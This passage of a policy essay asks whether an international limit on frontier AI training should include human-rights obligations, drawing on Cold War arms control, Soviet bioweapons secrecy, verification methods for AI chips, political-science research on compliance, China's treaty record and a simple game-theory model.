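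The argument for linking disarmament to rights is that governments that fear attack will not disarm on promises alone. They need to trust their rivals, and they can trust a rival only if they can learn what it is doing and why. They cannot learn this from a country that sends people to prison or a psychiatric hospital for stating facts.

Openness also gives citizens some control over their leaders. Sakharov told Drell that Soviet citizens had none and did not even know who had decided to invade Afghanistan in 1979. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (1983), a collection of his statements, he contrasted democracies, whose arms programmes go through public budgets and debate, with the Soviet Union, whose decisions the world learned of only afterwards. He also argued that if the Soviet government broke the human rights promises it had made at the UN and at Helsinki, others had no reason to trust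 its signature on anything else.

Sakharov called for international inspection groups in his Nobel lecture, but he thought they could work only if societies became more open.

### What Sakharov put first

Sakharov still favored making agreements with a closed state. Writing from exile under police guard, he said that preventing thermonuclear war "takes priority over other international problems". He supported SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and told Drell that disarmament talks must continue even when relations were bad. He thought a balance of forces would have to discourage attack in the meantime.

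At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless President Reagan kept his planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, within the limits of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years. In February 1987, two months after Gorbachev let him return to Moscow, Sakharov gave speeches to a Moscow forum urging his government to drop this condition. Time printed them as *Of Arms and Reforms*. He argued that the defence would not work, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with decoys and extra warheads, so the cuts did not have to wait.

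Two weeks later the Soviet leadership agreed to negotiate separately over medium-range missiles. Sakharov was not the only influence. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) reports that the day before the decision, a close adviser sent Gorbachev a memo urging the same step.

However, the condition Sakharov wanted to drop concerned another weapon, not human rights. In the same speeches, he said disarmament would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible without a solution to "political and humanitarian problems". He also thought reform would stall unless the arms race slowed. His position therefore doesn't support ignoring human rights in dealing with China or postponing a limit on frontier AI until China has a free press.

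### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Britain's draft included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it while negotiating the final text, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet government claimed to have no such weapons when it ratified the convention.

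The Soviet Union was in fact enlarging its biological weapons programme. In *Biohazard*, Alibek describes a network of more than forty sites run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation where he was second in command. By 1987 the network could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

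Layers of cover stories protected the secret. Local people were told that a Biopreparat institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. Staff with some clearance were told that it worked on defence against germ weapons. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew its purpose. CISSM counts 30 of them among the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia. When the convention took effect, Pravda reported it but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and order their destruction.

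Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, who defected in October 1989. Even then, Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, and Soviet hosts lied to the American and British experts who visited some of the sites in 1991.

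President Yeltsin admitted the Soviet germ weapons programme in April 1992. Russia says it has no germ weapons now, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. But it never opened its three main military laboratories to foreign visitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

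Sakharov's argument fits this history well, because a free press or an independent parliament might have exposed the programme years earlier. The programme was also kept secret within the government. CISSM names only four people who knew everything about it, and concludes that an agency with such powers will lie even to its political superiors. A foreign minister can therefore give a false assurance in good faith.

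Open countries also deceive. From about 1965 to 1971, American agencies secretly fed Moscow false information about US germ weapons. After President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, the agencies suggested the programme was continuing. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that Washington was cheating, but CISSM reports that the available Politburo documents never mention it.

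### Inspected missiles and a visible radar

In the same years, under the same leader, the Soviet Union kept a treaty that included inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and permanently monitored one factory in each country from outside. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

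The Soviet Union was still a largely closed society when it signed the treaty. Ten months earlier, the KGB, its secret police, had recorded Sakharov and von Hippel discussing arms control in Sakharov's flat. In January 1988, a month after the signing, Sakharov gave Gorbachev a list of people still held as political prisoners. But Gorbachev had begun to relax censorship, and *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes glasnost, or openness, as one of his advisers' strategies for ending the arms race. This change may have contributed to the treaty's success.

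The Soviet Union kept the missile treaty and broke the ban on germ weapons during the same thaw, so the thaw cannot explain the difference. Inspection is a better explanation, because only the missile treaty provided for it. It is not the only one, since missiles are also much easier to count than germs, and a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax.

Even the prospect of inspection seems to have affected the germ programme. CISSM reports that from late 1986 the Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors. However, advanced research continued, perhaps because it was easier to pass off as civilian work.

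In 1983 American satellites detected a Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty without the help of inspectors or free speech. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a defence of the interior. The satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not tell the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty until October 1989. That spring, some critics of the government, including Sakharov, had won seats in the parliament. Greater openness may therefore have helped to end the dispute.

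### Cheating and leaving

INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The US government says that Russia was testing a banned cruise missile by the late 2000s, which Russia denies. The timing suggests that inspections had helped prevent violations, but Russia had also become less free by then, which by Sakharov's argument would make it more likely to break the treaty. Inspectors could also visit only certain sites, so they might have missed the missile even if inspections had continued.

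The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing the Russian missile. It had already left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over the parties' territory. Sakharov predicted in 1987 that missile defence would lose its popularity in America once disarmament began. It did for some years, but the political majority later changed.

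All these departures were public, so other governments could respond to them. They cannot respond to a secret programme until they discover it. An open society therefore makes it easier to believe that a state is complying now, but it does little to make an agreement stable.

A government that cheats on a limit on AI training could get months ahead of the others, and may have trained its model before they start. If it instead left the agreement openly, with the four months' notice that Finke recommends, the others would have time to build their own models.

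### Open societies or open sites

The Soviet cases support opening the regulated sites more than opening society as a whole. The missile treaty worked while the Communist Party still ruled alone, and the germ programme survived several years of glasnost. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about, and they knew about the germ laboratories partly because of the defector Vladimir Pasechnik. Where a state can hide a whole site, outsiders still depend on insiders who are willing to reveal it.

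How much other states can rely on insiders to reveal a violation depends partly on how many people know about it and how likely each is to talk. Suppose 500 people know about a hidden training project, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling outsiders in any given year. The chance that they all keep quiet for five years is 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. If fear makes each of them ten times less likely to talk, that chance rises to 78 per cent.

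A government can also limit how many people know. If only 30 do, as at Vector, the secret has an 86 per cent chance of lasting five years even without the extra fear. These figures are only illustrative. They assume that each person decides independently whether to reveal the secret, but one arrest can silence a whole laboratory.

Democracies can keep large secrets too. During the Second World War the United States hid its atomic bomb project, which employed more than 100,000 people, from the public and most of Congress, though not from Soviet spies. AI may make such secrets easier to keep in any country. If AI agents do more of the work of building new models, a hidden project will need fewer people who could reveal it.

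### Which checks on AI need free speech

Most proposals for verifying a limit on frontier AI start with the chips. Inspectors could count them in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. It still recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor.

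Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could test the record by running a sample of the jobs again on computers that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs account for almost all of the chips' available time, too little is left for a forbidden training run. Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip to check its work, in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

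A government with no free press could accept all these checks, but it would find it harder to accept whistleblowers, journalists and honest staff interviews, which depend on people being able to speak freely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblowing and interviews to be effective, and they can test claims that cameras can't, such as what a laboratory intends to do next. But an engineer who fears for her family will say what her employer wants.

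Negotiators can reduce people's fear of speaking out without reforming the whole country. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to help their families leave with them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers asylum for a similar purpose.

Verification could probably replace most of the information an open society would provide about large training runs at known sites, if the technology works. Most of the methods still needed years of development when *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* appeared, though the paper argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Verification is a weaker substitute where a state hides chips it acquired before tracking began, or splits a training run among many small sites. It is weaker still against secret research into more efficient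 training, which may leave almost no physical trace.

These gaps are a reason to protect informants, which is a much smaller demand than a free press or a ban on mass surveillance. Legal protection may not be enough on its own, because an engineer whose messages the state reads cannot safely contact an inspector. An agreement would also have to give her a private way to talk to one. For example, inspectors could interview every senior employee alone, so that no one stands out for having asked to speak.

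### When better monitoring raises new demands

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines that the United States and China have promised to declare every training run above a certain size. To check this, each needs data about the other's chips, power use and network traffic. The same data could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. As AI improves, analysts will be able to extract more from the data, including data collected years earlier.

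A government that fears inspectors will spy on it will restrict what they see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley bases the last step on the history of nuclear testing, where there was no scientific answer to how much certainty was enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists.

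The visits to Russian germ laboratories in the 1990s broke down in a similar way. Russia demanded access to American military laboratories overseas and wanted to settle definitions and procedures before opening any military sites. CISSM regards these demands as a deliberate attempt to end the inspections. This fits Daley's warning that opponents can present an attempt to block an agreement as a technical requirement.

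Daley proposes designing monitoring systems to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and testing them jointly before negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. The INF Treaty shows that rivals can sometimes accept intrusive inspection, though in that case both wanted to get rid of the missiles.

The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests and banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside. This precedent favours a narrow agreement on AI, since checks on a surveillance ban would give both sides more reason to fear spying than checks on a training limit.

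### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to check each task against the text of a particular treaty and refuse any that would breach it. If two governments could prove to each other that they used only such agents, they would have less need for intrusive monitoring of the instructions each gave. The article concentrates on new treaties about AI but suggests that the idea could extend to existing ones, including those on human rights. An intelligence service's own AI agents might then refuse to help with unlawful surveillance.

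AI agents that refuse forbidden orders could be especially useful in a closed state, where officials may be too frightened to refuse such orders themselves. But outsiders would have to know that the agents in use are the ones they examined, and that the government has no others. Secure hardware could in principle show that the model running in a data centre is the one inspectors tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says existing chips are probably not secure enough against a determined state. It also says developers could probably teach current AI systems to refuse to violate agreements, given a few years of work, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

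A state could also keep a second set of agents without the restriction at a site inspectors don't know about, so chip tracking and informants would still be necessary. The agents would also be no stricter than the treaty, so under version 1, which exempts the security agencies, they would help an intelligence service train a model of any size.

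## What the evidence says about repressive governments and compliance

No set of checks covers everything, so an agreement on frontier AI would depend partly on how each government behaves when it expects to get away with cheating. Many people assume that governments that abuse their own people cheat more. Political scientists have tested parts of this assumption with data on wars, alliances and monetary promises. None of the data concern limits on AI, and most end by 2004. What each study measured also matters, because a government can be aggressive towards its neighbours and still keep its treaties.

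### Treaties that ask for little

States keep most of their treaties. By the early 1990s, scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had concluded that punishment was only a minor reason for this compliance. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, governments' limited capacity and unexpected social or economic change, and they recommended consultation and technical help instead of sanctions.

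Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states mostly choose treaties they can keep without much effort. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. Its orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a rival district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

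They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one state cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. In the model, threatening a two-period suspension is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Even threatening permanent suspension cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because beyond that point a state gains more by cheating than it would lose afterwards. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper limits need heavier punishment whenever each side does best by cheating while the other complies.

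Cold War arms control partly fits this account. The first SALT agreement, of 1972, froze each side's land-based missile launchers at roughly the number it already had or was building. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, went much deeper but made little provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements with weak enforcement exist, but doubt that these two were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

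The training limit that Scher and colleagues propose would be very deep, because without it companies would train much larger models. States' good average record of complying with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that any government, repressive or democratic, would comply with this limit.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, may be a better guide. Downs and colleagues report that specialists consider it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan and Fascist Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than announced. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, although the limit for such ships was 33,000. The US Navy claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight. Japan's violations were more systematic and often secret.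 American officials suspected some of them but did little, because a response was unpopular at home.

### Who signs a treaty

A selection effect is the distortion that arises because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 100 governments can join a treaty. Fifty like its aims and would follow its rules 90 per cent of the time even without it. The other fifty would follow them 30 per cent of the time. Forty of the willing governments and ten of the reluctant ones sign. Even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, signatories will comply 78 per cent of the time and non-signatories only 42 per cent. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly credit the treaty with the 36-percentage-point difference.

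Comparisons between regimes can go wrong in the same way. If democracies tend to sign treaties that match their existing policies, they will have a good record of keeping promises that required no change. An autocracy that signed only what its ruler already wanted would look just as reliable.

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Members that accept the article agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than similar countries that had not.

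Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own. In the roughly four years before countries accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Much of the compliance came before the promise because the IMF was encouraging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes of both signing and complying, such as a government's commitment to free markets. In this model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

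Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both attract states that intend to comply and make them comply more. They also found that von Stein's correction for selection explained little of the gap between the two studies. When they removed only this correction from her model, the estimated effect in the first year rose from about 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

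Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with countries that had not signed but had similar incomes, trade, past restrictions and political systems. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they examined. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. In a later review, Simmons wrote that almost all studies of how treaties affect states run into this kind of problem, and that the methods for dealing with it are "highly imperfect". The treaty probably held some governments to their promise, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

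### Does abuse at home predict aggression abroad?

American officials have usually called a state "rogue" because of what it does abroad, such as sponsoring terrorism. In *Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior*, Caprioli and Trumbore (2003) instead defined the term by conduct at home, combining measures of gender inequality, ethnic discrimination and state repression. They tested whether states that scored badly were more likely to use force first in an international dispute. Their later study, *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (2006), extended this work. According to *The Constructivist Peace*, an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Caprioli and Trumbore showed that a state's human rights record predicts violence between states even after allowing for whether it is a democracy.

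Others have found similar patterns. In 2006 David Sobek, Rodwan Abouharb and Christopher Ingram reported a "human rights peace", in which two states that both respected human rights were less likely to come into conflict, again after allowing for democracy. Mitchell and Trumbore, in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, found that a high rogue score could raise the chance that a state would claim another's territory by as much as 500 per cent. Such claims are rare, so the chance would still be low. If one pair of states in a thousand developed a claim in a given year, a 500 per cent increase would make it six in a thousand.

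Researchers disagree about the cause. Ethnic discrimination can provoke a rebellion that spreads across a border, even if the government is not aggressive. In *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence*, Caprioli and Trumbore (2003) asked whether rebellion is the only important link, or whether governments used to inequality and violence at home are also readier to use violence abroad. Burke-White, a legal scholar writing during George W. Bush's presidency, saw a correlation between repression and aggression in the wars that followed the Cold War, and thought this was a reason to make human rights part of American security policy.

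According to Duck of Minerva's summary of research by Peterson and Graham, states that abuse human rights also tend to be at peace with one another, because they share norms. Improving one country's record in an authoritarian region could therefore lead to more violence there. If this is right, peace depends partly on how similar two governments' norms are, and those of the United States and China are very different.

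Even a firm link between repression and war would be weak evidence about whether repressive governments comply with agreements. A government may seize an island without breaking an arms agreement, and one that has never invaded anyone can hide a laboratory. The link is more relevant to what a repressive government would do with a more capable model than to whether it would secretly train one.

### Do democracies keep their agreements better?

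Alliances provide a more direct test of whether states keep their promises. Brett Ashley Leeds studied alliances from 1816 to 1944 in which a war had triggered the allies' obligations. In 2003 she reported that democracies were less likely than other states to break their commitments. Major powers were more likely to break them, as were states whose relative power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The United States and China are both major powers, and advances in AI could change their relative power quickly.

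A year later Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies. They argued that elections bring in leaders who did not make the promise and whose supporters may not want to bear the burden of keeping it. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's defence. The two studies used different records of alliances and different tests of whether an ally had kept its promise, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

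In a 2009 study, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that states were more likely to break alliances after power passed to a leader with a different base of support, but only in non-democracies. This partly answers Gartzke and Gleditsch, because it suggests that democratic institutions hold new leaders to their predecessors' promises. However, alliance treaties usually have wide support in democracies, and the American departures from the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal show that a new administration can end an agreement its party dislikes.

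A democracy's record as an ally is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit on AI training. Alliances require a government to send people to fight, which voters may refuse, while a training limit requires it only to hold back.

In her original study of Article VIII, Simmons found that democracy made almost no difference to whether countries that had accepted the article complied with it between 1982 and 1995, once she allowed for other factors. The rule of law did matter. She measured it with a six-point rating that a consulting firm produced for investors, and a country with a high rating (5.7) was 45 percentage points less likely to break the rule than one with a low rating (2.3). Democracy and the rule of law do not always go together. Singapore, for example, has dependable commercial courts but has long restricted political opposition.

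Simmons also found that countries with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to break the rule, because restricting payments takes competent officials. Hiding a large training run would also take competent people, and both the United States and China have the engineers to attempt it.

Her explanation for the effect of the rule of law is less encouraging for an AI agreement. Investors trust countries with good courts, so those countries lose more money if they break a promise about payments. Investors would not punish a secret training run in the same way, because most would not know about it and those who did might expect to profit.

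### Rulers whom others can remove

Autocracies differ greatly from one another. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that many autocrats must answer to party officials or generals who can remove them. Such a leader risks punishment for making a threat and backing down, so other governments have reason to take the threat seriously. She tested this on international disputes from 1946 to 1999. Threats from single-party regimes were about as effective as those from democracies, while threats from personalist rulers, who control appointments and face no organised check, were less effective.

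Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this finding in 2012, pointing out that many of the disputes in the standard dataset contain no explicit threat. Using a smaller set of cases in which a state had clearly demanded something, they found no evidence that democracies' threats worked better than those of autocracies. Their result undermines the benchmark Weeks used, but not the idea that some autocrats have more to fear from their colleagues than other autocrats do.

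Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez applied a similar idea to cooperation in 2014. Using news reports of interactions between governments from 1990 to 2004, they found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist and military ones. They attribute this to the party's power to hold its leader to account, the limits on the leader's ability to change policy alone, and the greater openness of party government. But cooperation in such data includes signing a trade deal and making a friendly visit, neither of which shows that a government later keeps its word.

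The evidence closest to arms control comes from Christopher Way and Weeks, who reported in 2014 that personalist dictators were much more likely than other rulers to seek nuclear weapons. In two of the best-known cases, Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi ran secret programmes while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Democracies have also broken the treaty's rules, on a much smaller scale. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling inspectors.

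Researchers have usually classed China as a single-party regime, which would make it one of the more dependable autocracies. This classification has been harder to defend since 2018, when China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi Jinping is now in his third term and has removed many senior generals. Single-party regimes are expected to keep their promises because the party can punish a leader who breaks them, and if nobody in the party can punish Xi, that reasoning no longer applies to China. Other governments would need to know how much power his colleagues still have, which is very difficult to find out in a closed political system.

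### Would China sign in order to cheat?

The American writers Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that Chinese leaders know American courts would enforce a treaty in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed it in China.

To support this, Dodge and Hochberg say that China has long accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement, and they cite an article on the decline of America's telecoms equipment industry. China's trade record is relevant, but it does not show what China intends to do about AI. They also compare China with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. But by their own account, other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the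 will to respond, so the failure was one of enforcement. The Soviet record is mixed, since Moscow broke the ban on biological weapons but destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty.

They also argue that China would gain from a limit because it is behind in advanced models and chips. That is a plausible reason for China to sign. China would gain even if both sides complied, because a limit that stops the leader helps whoever is behind.

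Dodge and Hochberg claim that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, trained models, talent or electricity. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this case against verification. Yet Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips, which would be pointless if governments could not track chips at all. The two tasks do differ, because export controls can work at a few factories outside China, while inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres would need China's consent.

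McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, write that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Part of their evidence is that China refused to endorse a non-binding document on military AI. But a government that signs agreements intending to ignore them would have had little reason to refuse. They also say that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, a claim they do not limit to illiberal nations.

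American courts are a less certain safeguard than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular rights in the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, and ordered it to review their convictions. President Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that Texas did not have to, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

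### How a treaty could fail inside China

China's leaders could intend to keep an agreement and still fail to enforce it. The country's regulators answer to the party, and the industries they oversee can put pressure on them. Local officials advance their careers by attracting investment, so those in a city that hosts a leading AI company may prefer not to look closely at how its data centres are used.

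After China's central government launched a national clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Compliance improved only after the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local officials.

The same two provinces were at the centre of a breach of the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2019 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of a recent rise in global emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions from the region soon fell. The breach seems to have come from weak enforcement rather than a decision in Beijing. Outsiders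 could discover it only because the gas drifted across the border, and an AI training run leaves no such trace abroad.

A treaty that relied on an independent Chinese regulator would therefore be fragile. It could instead follow the model of civil nuclear power, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that are technically competent but not independent of the state. Inspectors could visit AI data centres themselves, and Beijing might even welcome information that does not pass through provincial officials. This design would also suit the United States, where companies have the money and motive to press regulators for leniency.

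### What China has done with its treaties

China has often complied with trade rulings, at least formally. After losing a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, it ended the disputed quotas and duties in 2015, though it imposed new export controls on some rare earths in 2025. In 2012, the WTO also ruled that China discriminated against foreign payment-card companies. China changed its rules, but American Express could not process domestic payments there until 2020, and Mastercard could not until 2024.

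China's record on weapons control improved under pressure. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but three years later a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. After the United States protested, China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors.

China has been least willing to comply where it sees its sovereignty at stake. In 2016 a tribunal set up under a law-of-the-sea convention that China had ratified ruled against its claims in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling. The United States behaved similarly in the 1980s, when it withdrew from a case Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice and then ignored the judgment.

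Hong Kong is the most relevant case for a broad agreement. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to preserve the territory's freedoms, including freedom of speech and assembly, for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law that the authorities have used to jail opposition politicians and close newspapers. Britain says the law broke the treaty, while China calls Hong Kong an internal affair.

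These cases are prominent rather than representative, so nobody can calculate from them how likely China is to keep a limit on AI. They suggest that China resists most when a promise restricts its control over territory or political opposition. A ban on AI surveillance would restrict that control. A training limit would also affect China's sovereignty, especially if inspectors entered military sites, but it would not restrict the party's methods of control.

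### Why a ban on repression might not improve compliance

Even if repressive governments do break more agreements, banning repression would improve compliance only if repression itself caused the breaches. In Weeks's account, a personalist ruler is unreliable because nobody can remove him. Such a ruler may both spy on his rivals and break treaties, and giving up one kind of surveillance software would not make him more accountable.

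Repression could also cause breaches directly. If officials are afraid to report bad news, a leader may not learn that a government agency is cheating. In that case, protecting whistleblowers would be the more direct remedy. The studies of war, alliances and payments cannot show which of these explanations is right, because none compares agreements that restrict repression with similar ones that do not.

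Von Stein's study of the IMF suggests a more direct way for negotiators to test whether a partner is serious. The IMF usually urged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had lifted most of their restrictions, and she argues that the burden of lifting them kept out governments that did not mean to comply. An AI agreement could similarly require each party to declare its chips, admit inspectors and halt its largest training runs before the agreement takes full effect. The United States and China would face the same test, based on the conduct the agreement is meant to limit. Later inspections would still be needed, because countries in the IMF data behaved best in the year they signed, and some brought back restrictions within a few years.

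## Whether adding domestic obligations strengthens or weakens an agreement

Asking a government to halt its largest training runs before an agreement takes effect would test whether it intends to keep the agreement's limit on those runs. A ban on AI surveillance would add a separate obligation, and governments cannot enforce it the way they enforce most arms agreements.

States enforce limits on AI training largely by reciprocity, answering a breach with a matching breach. If China trained a model above the ceiling, the United States could train one too, and China would lose the American restraint it had signed up for. But neither country could punish the other's breach of a surveillance ban by spying on its own citizens. Hathaway (2002) observes in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that retaliation has little or no force in human rights law, because a government that abuses its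 own citizens does not directly harm other states. Hathaway (2007) adds in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* that a state joining such a treaty gets only other states' promises to treat their own citizens well.

Version 3 of the hypothetical agreement avoids this problem by making the loss of the training limit the penalty for prohibited surveillance as well. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could permit this, because it lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end the whole treaty if the other violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. But a government that suspended the limit over surveillance would bring back the danger it had signed to avoid, for the sake of people in another country, so its rival might not believe the threat.

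### How a ban changes the temptation to cheat

Game theorists treat an agreement like this as a repeated game, in which each government decides every year whether to comply. Suppose the limit is worth 3 units a year to a government, compared with having no agreement. A government that cheats still gets the 3 that year, because its rival has not yet reacted, and gains another 2 from the forbidden training run. The rival then finds out and abandons the limit for good, so the cheater loses 3 in every later year.

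Whether this deters the government depends on its patience. Its discount factor, d, is the value it puts on a unit next year as a fraction of a unit today. All the later losses together come to 3d + 3d² + 3d³ and so on, which adds up to 3d / (1 − d). The government complies if this is at least as large as the gain of 2:

3d / (1 − d) ≥ 2, so 3d ≥ 2 − 2d, so d ≥ 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

The threshold is always the immediate gain divided by the sum of that gain and the yearly loss.

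If the agreement also bans AI surveillance, the government loses some control over its population, which lowers the agreement's value to it by 1, to 2 a year. If breaking either rule ends both, a government that cheats does best to break both, since the penalty is the same. It then gains 3 at once, 2 from the training run and 1 from resuming surveillance, and loses 2 a year afterwards. The threshold discount factor rises to 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A government with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep to the training limit if that were the only rule, but would break the combined agreement.

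If a ban lowers a government's payoff by c a year, it adds c to the immediate gain and takes c from the later loss, so the threshold is (2 + c) / 5. When c is 3, the threshold reaches 1, and no government is that patient, because the agreement is then worthless to the government even if it lasts forever.

The other side could offer something in return, such as lower tariffs or access to advanced chips. Suppose this reward is worth 2 a year to the government, and the other side provides it at the end of each year after seeing that the government complied. The agreement is then worth 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 a year. A government that breaks both rules still gains 3 but loses that year's reward, for a net gain of 1. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

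The table includes two variants, one in which the other side pays the reward at the start of each year and one in which it offers the reward for keeping only the limit.

| Agreement | Immediate gain from cheating | Loss in each later year | Lowest discount factor at which the government complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Limit and ban costing 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Limit and ban costing 3 | 5 | 0 | None |
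| Limit, ban costing 1, reward of 2 after compliance | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Limit, ban costing 1, reward of 2 in advance | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
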